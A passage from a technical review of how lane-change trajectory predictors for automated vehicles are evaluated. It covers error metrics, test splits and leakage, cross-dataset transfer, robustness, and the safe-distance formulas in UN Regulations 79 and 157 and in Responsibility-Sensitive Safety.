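The model's lead grows at the new sites. These results also help with a weakness of the original test, which is that the team assigned lane changes to the training and test sets at random rather than by crash. With about 27 lane changes per crash, most test cases must share a crash scene with training examples. The new sites share no crash scenes with the training data, and the error rose by only 7 to 10% there, so the overlap probably did not lower the original error much.

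However, all three sites show drivers passing a crash in the morning peak, so the transfer results give no evidence about a lane change at 30 m/s, where the new follower may be 60 m behind rather than a few car lengths and so has more time to yield.

### The average of 20 samples

Many papers on generative models report only the error of the best sample. Chen and colleagues report the average error over 20 samples, because on the road nobody knows in advance which sample will be right, and a model that scatters its forecasts widely will sometimes produce an accurate one by chance. In one of their examples, a lane changer moves at 0.65 m/s while the new follower refuses to yield. Without the yielding predictor, a few of the model's 100 samples follow the true path, but most miss it, and the average ADE is 0.82 m. The 2018 LSTM, which predicts a single path, has an ADE of 0.61 m, and the full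 model averages 0.35 m.

The average error across samples is more representative than the best-sample error for a planner that acts on a randomly chosen sample, but it favours models that leave out the less likely manoeuvre, the same failure as posterior collapse. Suppose a car has an 80% chance of staying in its lane and a 20% chance of ending up 3.5 m to the side. A model that samples the two outcomes with the correct probabilities has an average error of 1.12 m, since 32% of its samples disagree with what happens. A model that always predicts staying has an average error of only 0.70 m. When scored on the best of 20 samples, the correct model has an error of about 1 cm, while the other model's error is still 0.70 m.

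The yielding predictor could lower the average error by moving the samples closer to the true path or by narrowing their spread. The mean squared error is the squared error of the average path plus the variance of the samples, so narrowing alone improves the score. Narrowing also reduces the number of predicted crashes that never happen, which Chen and colleagues count in a separate test. A narrower forecast is safer to plan with only if the true path still falls inside it as often as the model's probabilities imply. They do not report the coverage of the predicted region, which is needed to check this.

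## Error measures and test design

Chen and colleagues averaged the error over 20 samples instead of using only the best one. This choice can change which of two models looks better, as can any other choice of score or test cases. A model may have a low error because it predicts lane changes well, because the test contains few of them, or because the lane changes are already half finished when the forecast starts.

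### The average of left and right

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow lorry in the middle of three lanes, each 3.5 m wide. The driver will move left with a probability of 60% and right with 40%. If $Y$ is the final sideways position, with mean $\mu$, the expected squared error of a forecast $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(c-\mu)^2$$

The best forecast by this measure is therefore the mean, which lies 0.7 m to the left of the middle lane's centre.

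| Forecast | RMSE | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane | 4.43 m | 2.80 m |
| Right lane | 5.42 m | 4.20 m |
| Average path | 3.43 m | 3.36 m |

The average path, like the halfway forecast between two lanes, has the lowest RMSE, although here it runs into the back of the lorry. ADE and FDE do not square the distance, so a left-lane forecast scores best on them in this case. But these scores do not improve if a model also predicts that the driver may go right.

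### Best-of-K error, miss rate and negative log-likelihood

Other scores allow a forecast to contain several paths. Let a model predict $K$ endpoints $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{i,k}$ for vehicle $i$, which actually ends at $\mathbf{y}_i$. With $d_i=\min_k\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{i,k}-\mathbf{y}_i\rVert$ for the distance to the closest endpoint,

$$\mathrm{minFDE}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i,\qquad \mathrm{MR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbb{1}[d_i>2\text{ m}],\qquad \mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\log p(\mathbf{y}_i\mid\mathbf{X}_i)$$

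minFDE is the smallest final error among the $K$ predicted paths, and minADE is the smallest average error over the whole path. The miss rate (MR) is the share of vehicles for which no predicted endpoint falls within a set distance of the true one. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses 2 m. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when the model gave a high probability density to what happened.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry goes left and ends 1.5 m further back than every forecast position. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, except the last, whose standard deviation across the road is 3.5 m.

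| Forecast | Best final error | Miss | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 60%, right 40% | 1.50 m | No | 2.63 |
| Left 5%, right 95% | 1.50 m | No | 5.11 |
| Average path | 3.18 m | Yes | 17.80 |
| Average path, wide spread | 3.18 m | Yes | 4.39 |

The first two forecasts get the same best-of-two error, although the second gives the left lane only a 5% chance. The main score of Argoverse 2, a large dataset of city driving, partly corrects this by adding $(1-p)^2$ to the best error, where $p$ is the probability of the closest path. The two forecasts then score 1.66 and 2.40 m. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so it matters little when errors reach several metres.

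The likelihood distinguishes all four forecasts, but a single confident mistake can dominate its average. The likelihood also depends on the unit of length. NGSIM lists positions in feet, and expressing the density per square foot instead of per square metre raises the NLL by 2.38, nearly the whole difference between the first two rows.

A larger $K$ makes best-of-$K$ errors look better, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns. A program that picks one of three lanes at random, using no information about the driver, finds the right one 33% of the time with one guess, 91% with six and 99.97% with 20.

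The miss rate has a different problem on motorways. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, a predicted path that ends on the lane line is 1.75 m from the centre of either lane, so it counts as a hit whichever lane the car takes. A path that ends in the correct lane but 2.5 m too far ahead counts as a miss. Waymo's benchmark defines a hit using a rectangle aligned with the vehicle's heading, which can allow more error along the road than across it.

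The scores also conflict with one another. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) trained one model on Waymo data and varied only how they chose its six reported endpoints. Choosing endpoints to keep distance error small gave a best-of-six final error of 1.03 m and a miss rate of 12.0%, while choosing them to cover more of the possible outcomes gave 1.33 m and 9.0%.

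A model can improve its distance scores by placing several endpoints close together around the most likely outcome, but it can improve its miss rate by spreading them out. On a motorway, clustering could put all six endpoints in the current lane at slightly different speeds. Knoche and colleagues recommend training for likelihood and choosing the endpoints afterwards. This also reveals which models predict probabilities poorly. When they chose endpoints based on the probabilities from QCNet, another predictor, one version's best-of-six error rose from 1.34 to 2.96 m because its original six paths were good but the distribution around them was poor.

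### Error across the road and along it

A planner needs a car's sideways position to predict which lane it will be in, and its position along the road to calculate the gap. *Enhancing lane changing trajectory prediction on highways* (Xiao, Bo and colleagues, 2024) reports mean absolute errors of 0.041 m across the road and 1.842 m along it for 5 s predictions of lane changes in highD. Combining the two into one distance gives about 1.84 m. If the sideways error were ten times larger, the combined figure would rise by only 2%.

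Sideways error affects when, or whether, the forecast shows a car entering the next lane. The example car from earlier, which takes 7.5 s to change lanes, is moving sideways at 0.73 m/s when it crosses the line. An error of 0.041 m shifts the predicted crossing by 0.06 s, and an error of 0.5 m shifts it by 0.7 s. A larger error can leave the predicted path in the old lane, so the planner receives a forecast with no lane change.

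A sideways error of 4 cm is close to the 3 cm measurement error that Krajewski and colleagues found in highD. Lane changes on those motorways vary so much in length that a forecast made before the car starts to move sideways could hardly be that accurate, so the test cases probably begin when the movement is well under way.

The error along the road matters more for the gap, because the gap depends on two vehicles. If the forecasts for the new leader and the new follower each have a mean error of 1.84 m, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the predicted gap is off by 2.6 m on average, and one gap in 20 is off by more than 6.4 m, which is longer than a car.

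Few papers directly measure error in the predicted spacing between vehicles. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* comes close with its joint displacement error, which compares the predicted and true relative positions of each pair of vehicles. On I-80, its network DSiGAT had a joint error of 1.22 m, 13% lower than the 1.41 m of the best baseline, GRIP++. DSiGAT's RMSE for single vehicles was at least 37% lower at every horizon. The two measures average errors differently, but the comparison suggests that predictions of spacing improved much less than predictions of single vehicles' positions.

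Papers also often leave unclear whether an error is for a single moment or an average over the whole prediction. Xiao and colleagues give theirs "in 5 s prediction duration", which could mean the error at the fifth second or the average over all five. An average of 1.84 m would mean a final error of twice that (3.7 m) if errors grow in proportion to time, or three times that (5.5 m) if they grow with the square of time. DSiGAT's scores have the same ambiguity, because its RMSE formula averages over all time steps while its tables list separate errors for 1, 2, 3 and 4 s.

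### When easy cases dominate the average

Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, showed how much an overall average can mislead. They compared a constant-velocity forecast, an LSTM and MotionCNN, a convolutional network that came third in Waymo's prediction challenge. The challenge scores only about 7% of the recorded trajectories, chosen because they are interesting. The table gives the vehicles' ADE in metres, using the best of six predicted paths for MotionCNN.

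| Model | Challenge cases | All other cases | Standing still | Starting to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 2.03 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.06 |

MotionCNN is the best model on the challenge cases but the worst on all others, even with six predictions for each path. The LSTM was trained on all trajectories, while MotionCNN was trained only on those in the challenge, where vehicles almost never stand still. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training data more than differences in network design.

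The last column is the most relevant to lane changes. The constant-velocity model has the lowest error for vehicles that start to move, although it always predicts that they will stay where they are. A car that starts late in the 8 s covers little distance, so failing to predict the start adds little error. Similarly, a model that never predicts a lane change can have a low error if the car only begins to drift near the end of the horizon.

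Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues had no separate class for lane changes. A small example shows why one is needed. Suppose 95% of test cases are lane keeping and 5% are lane changes, and two models have these RMSEs:

| Model | Lane keeping | Lane changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | 5.0 m | 3.13 m |
| B | 2.8 m | 6.5 m | 3.09 m |

Model B has the lower overall error, although its error in lane changes is 30% larger. Overall accuracy can similarly hide weaker performance on lane changes in classification. On highD, Shi and colleagues' classifiers stayed at or above 99% accuracy up to a 3 s horizon, while their F1 scores for lane changes fell.

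The mix of manoeuvres in a test also makes errors from different papers hard to compare. Convolutional pooling had an error of 7.66 m on NGSIM in Chugh and colleagues' balanced test, but 3.87 m in Hasan and colleagues' test. Hasan and colleagues' errors for each manoeuvre would combine to 6.02 m if their test had equal numbers of lane-keeping cases, left changes and right changes, so the mix alone could explain more than half of the difference.

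Separate scores for each manoeuvre let readers recalculate the average for any road. Cao and colleagues report them for 1,836 lane-keeping cases, 428 left changes and 502 right changes. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues propose judging a predictor by how the vehicle drives with it.

### Before or after the drift begins

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* removes all cases in which the car crosses the line inside the observation window. When the window ends, the car has therefore not yet crossed the line, but it has already begun to move sideways. The table shows DSiGAT's F1 scores on highD alongside the position of the 7.5 s example car at the end of the window.

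| Window ends before crossing | Car's drift | F1, left | F1, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.09 m | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| 2 s | 0.45 m | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| 1 s | 1.04 m | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| 0 s | 1.75 m | 97.9% | 96.3% |

In the last row, the car is already halfway into the next lane, so the model only has to recognise what it is doing. The first row tests anticipation, but the alternatives are easier to tell apart than they would be on the road. All lane-keeping cases come from at least 5 s before or after any lane change, so the test has no cars that cross just after the horizon ends. It also has few hesitant drivers who drift and return, because a lane change counts only if the car stays in the new lane.

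Both rules use information about the future, which an automated vehicle does not have when it decides whether a forecast is worth making. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* similarly discards cases with more than one lane change within the horizon.

Other tests mix early and late cases. Peng and colleagues take their lane-change samples from 0 to 4 s before the crossing. If these times are evenly spread, the example car's body already touches the line in a third of its samples. The average error over such a mix can be low even if the model fails in all the early cases, which give the planner the most time to react.

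### Splits and leakage

Chen and colleagues divided the lane changes into training and test sets before slicing them into samples, which kept near-copies of training examples out of the test set. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) does the reverse, cutting highD into 194,115 samples with a sliding window and then dividing them at random, with 80% for training. If a vehicle supplies three samples and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is $1-0.2^2$, or 96%. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 98.13%, which cannot be right if its accuracies for the three manoeuvres are 97.2%, 96.0% and 95.7%, because the overall accuracy is a weighted average of those three and cannot exceed the highest.

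Leakage helps some models more than others. *Protocol before progress* (2026) measured this on ship tracks by comparing a random split with one that kept each ship's windows together. With the ships kept separate, the validation error of a Transformer given absolute positions fell for 14 rounds of training and then rose. With the random split, it fell until round 29, because the model could memorise the routes of ships that appeared in both the training and validation sets. Models given only movement relative to the ship gained little from the random split. For cars, the same risk applies to any model that receives map coordinates, such as Abouras and Elias's network, which relied heavily on the vehicle's position on the ramp.

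Even a split by vehicle can leak test data into training when the model's inputs include neighbouring vehicles' tracks. Suppose car A is in the training set and its new follower B is in the test set. B's track during the lane change appears in training as part of A's surroundings, and A's recorded future reflects what B did. Splitting by time prevents this if the gap between the training and test periods is long enough for all the vehicles to leave the road section.

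A split by time or recording still tests the model on roads from its training data. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a model for lines of cars following one another, uses highD recordings 1–45 for training, 46–50 for tuning and 51–60 for testing. Since most of the recordings come from one site, the test recordings may show the same road as the training recordings. The paper therefore also tests the model on NGSIM without retraining it or recalculating the averages used to scale its inputs. This test is stricter because the model, like an automated vehicle on a new road, has no recordings of that road to adjust to.

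### Transfer to another dataset

*UniTraj* (2024) trained several models on each of three large driving datasets and tested them on the others. For every model, training on Waymo data transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. The paper attributes this to the greater number and variety of Waymo's samples.

The more recent STEP platform lets researchers run different models on the same data, with the same splits and scores. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four models on Argoverse 2, a dataset mostly from the United States, and tested them on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives the best-of-six ADE in metres and the AUC for predicting whether a driver would enter ahead of a car already in the roundabout. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

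| Model | ADE, trained on Argoverse 2 | ADE, then adapted to rounD | ADE, trained on rounD | AUC, trained on Argoverse 2 | AUC, trained on rounD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| FJMP | 5.81 | 2.61 | 2.02 | 0.966 | 0.990 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.974 | 0.986 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.978 | 0.974 |

Moving to another country and road type roughly doubles or triples the distance error, but the models still predict which drivers will accept a gap almost as well. FJMP has the largest distance errors in all three columns, yet its AUC after training on rounD is tied for the best. Choosing a model by distance error would therefore rule out one that predicts the decision as well as any other.

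The probabilities transfer much less well than the ranking of drivers. The expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, was between 0.42 and 0.50 for the models trained only on Argoverse 2. Training on rounD reduced it to 0.26 for FJMP but left the others at 0.42 or more. A planner that brakes when the probability passes a threshold could not rely on these probabilities. Each probability was also based on only six predicted paths.

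Adapting the models took a twentieth of the training rounds, and most of the adapted models performed nearly as well as the models trained on rounD alone. This is encouraging for a company that can record a new area before its cars drive there.

### Chance differences between training runs

Schumann and colleagues also trained each model nine times on Argoverse 2, each time with a different ninth of the data as the test set and a different random start. On the standard test set, FJMP appeared to beat Wayformer at predicting all vehicles jointly. Across the nine runs, FJMP's results varied so much that it could be better or worse than Wayformer. AutoBot's results also varied widely, while Wayformer's stayed close together.

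Their own experiment on input data also relies on a single training run for each figure. With 4.5 s of history, ADAPT's best-of-six final error was 1.73 m when it received a position every 0.5 s, 1.45 m at every 0.25 s and 2.21 m at every 0.1 s. The team suggests that very dense input leads models to fit meaningless detail. This is plausible, but the nine-run experiment shows how much results can vary between runs.

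### Tracker output and disturbed input

Most tests use cleaned tracks, but the tracks in a moving car can break off, jump or start late, as when a new follower emerges from behind a lorry. In Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues' tests, a constant-velocity model had the lowest ADE for vehicles first detected 0.1 s before the forecast, at 1.32 m compared with 2.75 m for MotionCNN.

In *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to test a model's robustness. Researchers can select difficult cases from the recordings or disturb the input, for example by deleting observations or adding noise. Many of the 17 papers in the survey also train on disturbed data, which tends to make forecasts from clean data worse, so a paper has to report results on both clean and disturbed data. The survey also criticises the heavy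 use of ADE and FDE, because a large displacement error does not necessarily lead to a collision.

Noise affects lane changes more than lane keeping. In DSiGAT's test on I-80, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the inputs lowered the F1 for lane keeping from 93% to 76% and for right changes from 87% to 62%. However, the test used the same 0.5 for positions in metres, speeds in metres per second and accelerations in metres per second squared, although speeds and accelerations calculated from positions are usually much noisier than the positions. It also left the lane numbers correct, while a real tracker would often get them wrong for a car close to the lane line.

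A more realistic test feeds the model the output of an actual tracker. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) did this for pedestrians. Giving the model an estimate of the tracker's uncertainty, instead of a smoothed track, reduced the distance errors and made the predicted probabilities more reliable. *HiMAP* (2026) addresses complete tracking failure. On Argoverse 2, it performed nearly as well as the best models that use tracks, and much better than the baselines when no tracks were available.

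The most severe tests use adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for small changes to a vehicle's past path that increase the forecast error. In the STEP experiments, changes of up to 0.25 m raised the error of the Wayformer model trained on rounD from 1.36 to about 10.2 m. An attack designed against ADAPT raised its error only from 1.74 to 1.82 m, and to 2.32 m when changes of up to 1 m were allowed.

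Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker would not need to know which model a car uses, because attacks designed against one model also worked on others. But Wayformer's error stayed between 10.1 and 10.4 m whichever model the attack targeted and whether changes to the tracks were limited to 0.25 or 1 m. If the specific changes had caused the error, larger changes aimed at Wayformer itself should have increased it. Something common to all the altered tracks, such as the smoothing applied to them, may have caused the error instead. Running Wayformer on tracks that were processed the same way but not attacked would show whether it did.

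### The minimum a paper should report

A reader can interpret a lane-change error only if the paper gives at least the following:

- The number of left changes, right changes and lane-keeping cases in the test, and the rules for leaving cases out.
- Whether the split separates windows, vehicles, recordings or sites, and how far apart the windows start.
- The time from the forecast to the line crossing, and how far the car has already drifted.
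- Errors across and along the road for each manoeuvre at each second, with a high percentile as well as the average. For gap acceptance, the error in the gap itself belongs here too.
- For forecasts with several paths, the value of $K$, how the model chose the paths, and the likelihood with its unit. The paper should also state how often the true position fell inside the predicted region.
- The constant-velocity error on the same cases. *Protocol before progress* divides every error by this figure, which partly corrects for one test being easier than another.
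- The spread over several training runs, and a result from at least one road that played no part in training or tuning.
- Whether the input was a cleaned recording or the output of a tracker that had access only to past frames.

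## Safe-distance rules and how prediction error changes them

Error measures compare a forecast with the path a vehicle took, but a planner uses the forecast to check whether the gap in the target lane will be long enough. An error therefore matters if it makes a gap that is too short appear sufficient. United Nations rules give a formula for the space needed behind the vehicle changing lanes. The formula includes the speed of the vehicle that will be following it, so an error in forecasting that speed changes both the gap the planner expects and the gap it needs.

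### The critical distance in Regulation 79

*UN Regulation No. 79* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2018) covers cars that steer themselves into the next lane after the driver switches on the indicator. Under its lane-change rule, the situation is critical if a faster vehicle behind in that lane (the "approaching vehicle") would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far behind as the lane-changing car travels in one second.

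Let $v$ be the lane changer's speed, which the formula holds constant, and $v_{\text{rear}}$ the approaching vehicle's speed when the lane changer's front tyre reaches the line. For $t_B=0.4$ s the approaching vehicle keeps its speed, and the distance shrinks by $(v_{\text{rear}}-v)\,t_B$. It then brakes at $a=3$ m/s² until the speeds match. That takes $(v_{\text{rear}}-v)/a$ seconds at half the original speed difference on average, so the distance shrinks by another $(v_{\text{rear}}-v)^2/(2a)$. What remains must be at least $v\,t_G$, with $t_G=1$ s. The critical distance is the sum:

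$$S=(v_{\text{rear}}-v)\,t_B+\frac{(v_{\text{rear}}-v)^2}{2a}+v\,t_G$$

For a lane changer at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and an approaching vehicle at 33 m/s, this gives 3.2 + 10.7 + 25.0 = 38.9 m. If the approaching vehicle is travelling at 35 m/s, it gives 4.0 + 16.7 + 25.0 = 45.7 m.

The formula uses the approaching vehicle's actual speed only up to 130 km/h. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car might approach at 45 m/s (162 km/h). The critical distance is then 50 m with the cap and 99.7 m without it. A driver approaching at that speed who found a car pulling out 50 m ahead would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² or harder to avoid hitting it.

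### How a speed error changes the distance

Differentiating the formula shows how much the required distance grows with the approaching vehicle's speed:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial v_{\text{rear}}}=t_B+\frac{v_{\text{rear}}-v}{a}$$

At speeds of 25 and 33 m/s, each 1 m/s of speed error changes the required gap by about 3.1 m (0.4 + 8/3). A position error of 10 cm at ten frames a second gives a speed error of 0.7 m/s, which would change the required gap by about 2 m.

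Suppose the planner estimates that the vehicle behind is travelling at 33 m/s and accepts a gap of 38.9 m. If the vehicle is travelling at 35 m/s, the gap is 6.8 m too short. To stay one second behind, the other driver would have to brake at 5.1 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². If that driver still brakes at 3 m/s², the distance falls to 18.2 m, or about 0.7 s of travel, which breaks the rule but is still far from a collision.

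The one-second gap provides that protection, but it depends only on the lane changer's own speed. It is therefore shortest for slow lane changers, which faster traffic often closes on most quickly. The last column of the table shows how far the planner could underestimate the approaching vehicle's speed before braking at 3 m/s² would no longer prevent contact.

| Lane changer | Approaching vehicle | Critical distance | Extra gap per 1 m/s | Speed error that leads to contact |
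|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 33 m/s | 38.9 m | 3.1 m | 6.1 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 35 m/s | 45.7 m | 3.7 m | 5.4 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 30 m/s | 84.7 m | 7.1 m | 1.4 m/s |

An error of 1.4 m/s is harmless in the first row but uses up the whole margin in the last. The last row applies to a car that pulls out of a queue into flowing traffic, so that car needs a much more accurate speed estimate than one overtaking a lorry.

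### Regulation 157 and lane changes to a safe stop

UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping applies when the system drives without the driver's input. It keeps the 3 m/s² and the one-second gap, but allows the 0.4 s delay only if the system has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while the automated vehicle drifted towards the line. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 s, presumably because the driver of a vehicle that the system could not detect properly may not have seen the drift either and needs another second to react.

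At 25 and 33 m/s, the longer delay raises the required distance from 38.9 to 46.9 m and its sensitivity to speed from 3.1 to 4.1 m per 1 m/s. In the 7.5 s example lane change, the car drifts for about 2.4 s before its side touches the line, so the system would normally have the required one second. It might not if the approaching vehicle came out from behind a lorry late in the drift.

Looser values apply when the system has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, for example because the driver has not taken over when asked. The system only has to "aim" to respect these looser values.

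| Lane change | Braking | Delay | Remaining gap | Distance at 25 and 33 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, follower seen for 1 s | 3.0 m/s² | 0.4 s | 1.0 s | 38.9 m |
| Regular, follower not seen for 1 s | 3.0 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 46.9 m |
| Safe stop, strictest case | 3.7 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 44.8 m |
| Safe stop, loosest case | 3.7 m/s² | 0 s | 0.5 s | 21.1 m |

The least strict rule applies only when the indicator has been on for 3 s, the vehicle has drifted visibly for at least 1 s, the vehicle behind is fully detected, and the move is towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. The required distance is then about half the usual one, because staying in a live lane with nobody driving is also dangerous.

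If the new follower is no faster than the automated vehicle, the required distance is only what the follower travels in 1.0 s, or in 0.7 s for a safe stop.

### When the sensors detect nobody

A vehicle may be approaching from beyond the range of the rear sensors. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to assume that one is at the edge of that range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. With a limit of 120 km/h, a car at 25 m/s needs a rear detection range of 78 m.

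The United Nations regulation on driver assistance, No. 171, uses the same braking, delays and remaining gap, but it assumes that an undetected vehicle is travelling at only the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. In the same example, this requires a view of 39.9 m. If the system proposes the lane change and the driver confirms it, the assumed speed is 10% above the limit, again up to 130 km/h, and the required view is 50 m. The driver is also supposed to watch the mirrors. The regulation's original 2024 text left blank the section on lane changes that the system starts by itself.

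Regulation 79 also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate a minimum speed for changing lanes from the rearward sensor range. The manufacturer declares this range, which must be at least 55 m. With a range of 55 m and a vehicle assumed to be approaching from behind at 130 km/h, the minimum speed is 23.5 m/s, or about 85 km/h. The system can change lanes at a lower speed if it has detected a vehicle within its range and the situation is not critical according to the formula.

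On a road without a speed limit, even 160 km/h is too low an assumed speed for the approaching car. A car approaching at 200 km/h would need a gap of 193 m to a lane changer travelling at 25 m/s. An amendment of June 2025 addresses this by limiting regular lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a list of changes to the regulation since 2022.

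### The clauses that require a forecast

The critical distance is calculated from speeds measured when the car reaches the lane marking, but the decision to change lanes comes earlier. UNECE Regulation 79 requires the car to reach the marking 3 to 5 s after the driver switches on the indicator. If the situation becomes critical before the car reaches it, the system must cancel the lane change.

Regulation 157 states the need for prediction more openly:

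- Before the system switches on the indicator, the target lane must have enough free space, or the system must expect it "to become available shortly".
- The system must anticipate finishing the lane change before traffic brings the vehicle to a standstill.
- At the line, it must expect the relevant part of the target lane to stay free for the whole crossing. This includes vehicles two lanes away that may be heading for the same space.
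- In judging the distance, it must allow for its own acceleration or braking.

None of these clauses gives a prediction horizon or a probability, so a manufacturer has to decide how certain an expectation must be.

The first clause can be used to calculate the effect of a forecast error. Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and switches on its indicator 3 s before it reaches the line, while the new follower is travelling at 33 m/s. If both hold their speeds, as forecast, the gap shrinks by 24 m in that time, so it must start at 62.9 m to be the required 38.9 m at the line. If the follower instead accelerates gently, at 0.5 m/s², then after 3 s it is 2.25 m further ahead than forecast and travelling at 34.5 m/s. The gap is then only 36.6 m, while the required distance has risen to 43.8 m.

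A position error of 2.25 m has therefore produced a shortfall of 7.2 m, and more than two thirds of it comes from the speed. For a small acceleration error $\delta a$ over a horizon $h$, the shortfall is roughly

$$\delta S\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta a\,h^2+\left(t_B+\frac{v_{\text{rear}}-v}{a}\right)\delta a\,h$$

RMSE, ADE and FDE measure only the position error in the first term. Two models with the same position error can therefore differ in how often they misjudge a gap, so a paper on lane-change prediction should also report the error in predicted speed.

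In this example, the system would measure the gap again at the line and cancel the lane change. The error wastes some time and may confuse the driver behind, who has seen the vehicle signal and drift without changing lanes. The vehicle can also abort the lane change after crossing the line, but it must then steer back into a lane that may no longer be free.

A vehicle two lanes away is harder to deal with because no formula covers it. Under Regulation 157, the system must judge whether that vehicle will move over from its indicator, its motion and the traffic around it. The system's sensors must cover at least 9 m to each side of its own vehicle's centre, enough for two 3.5 m lanes. If they cannot read another vehicle's indicator, the system may generally start to cross into the new lane only if that vehicle's movement clearly will not conflict. Lane-change classifiers predict whether a vehicle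 will move over, and De Cristofaro and colleagues' Transformer missed 3.9% of lane changes when predicting up to 3 s ahead.

The distance the automated vehicle needs behind it also depends on its own plan. If it has to slow down for its new leader at the 2 m/s² that the regulation normally allows, for two seconds after reaching the line, that distance rises from 38.9 to 45.8 m. A wrong forecast for the vehicle in front can therefore make the gap behind too short.

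### The cut-in rule

When another vehicle cuts in, Regulation 157 requires the automated vehicle to avoid a collision if the other vehicle holds a lower speed, has visibly moved sideways for at least 0.72 s, and leaves a time to collision of

$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\text{ m/s}^2}+0.35\text{ s}$$

The system measures this when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the line. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a speed difference $v_{\text{rel}}$ over a distance of $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$, and dividing that distance by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the first term, a time of $v_{\text{rel}}/12$. The second term is a delay before the brakes act.

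If the roles are reversed, the automated vehicle is travelling at 33 m/s when a car cuts in at 25 m/s. The limit is 8/12 + 0.35 = 1.02 s, or 8.1 m at the 8 m/s closing speed. The automated vehicle must therefore avoid hitting a car that cuts in 8.1 m ahead, but must leave 38.9 m when it changes lanes itself. Most of the difference is the one-second gap, which the cut-in rule omits because it only requires the vehicle to avoid contact.

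A system could meet this rule without predicting a lane change. The example car reaches the reference point about 1.8 s after it has drifted 0.2 m. The fastest lane change that Li and colleagues timed took 3.56 s, and the same interval would be 0.84 s if its path had the same shape. The system can therefore wait for the drift, confirm it and still have the 0.72 s.

Predicting a cut-in lets the automated vehicle brake more gently. At the legal limit it has to brake at 6 m/s², and the regulation classes anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. If the system recognised the cut-in one second earlier, when the distance was still 16.1 m, it could brake at 2.4 m/s² with the same delay. Gentler braking also protects the driver behind.

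The rule assumes that a car cutting in keeps its speed, so it does not cover a car that cuts in and then brakes. In such cases the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and no formula gives the distance this requires.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, take a different approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), replaces the forecast with limits on what each driver could reasonably do. For two vehicles in one lane, it supposes that the front one suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear one accelerates during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

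$$d=\max\!\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the rear and front speeds, $\rho$ is the response time and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear vehicle's greatest acceleration. The rear vehicle brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front one at no more than $b_{\max}$.

For the same speeds of 33 and 25 m/s, with $\rho=0.4$ s, $a_{\text{acc}}=2$ m/s² and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the RSS safe distance is 165 m if $b_{\min}$ is 3 m/s², as in the UN formula, and 69.5 m if it is 6 m/s². Both are well above the UN formula's 38.9 m, even though RSS leaves no gap at the end, because RSS requires the follower to be able to stop. In the UN formula, the follower only has to slow to 25 m/s because the lane changer continues at a steady speed.

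RSS needs accurate speeds but no learned forecast. With $b_{\min}$ at 6 m/s², an error of 1 m/s in the follower's speed changes the safe distance by about 6 m, twice as much as in the UN formula. The effect is larger because the braking term in RSS depends on the follower's full speed rather than the difference between the two vehicles' speeds.

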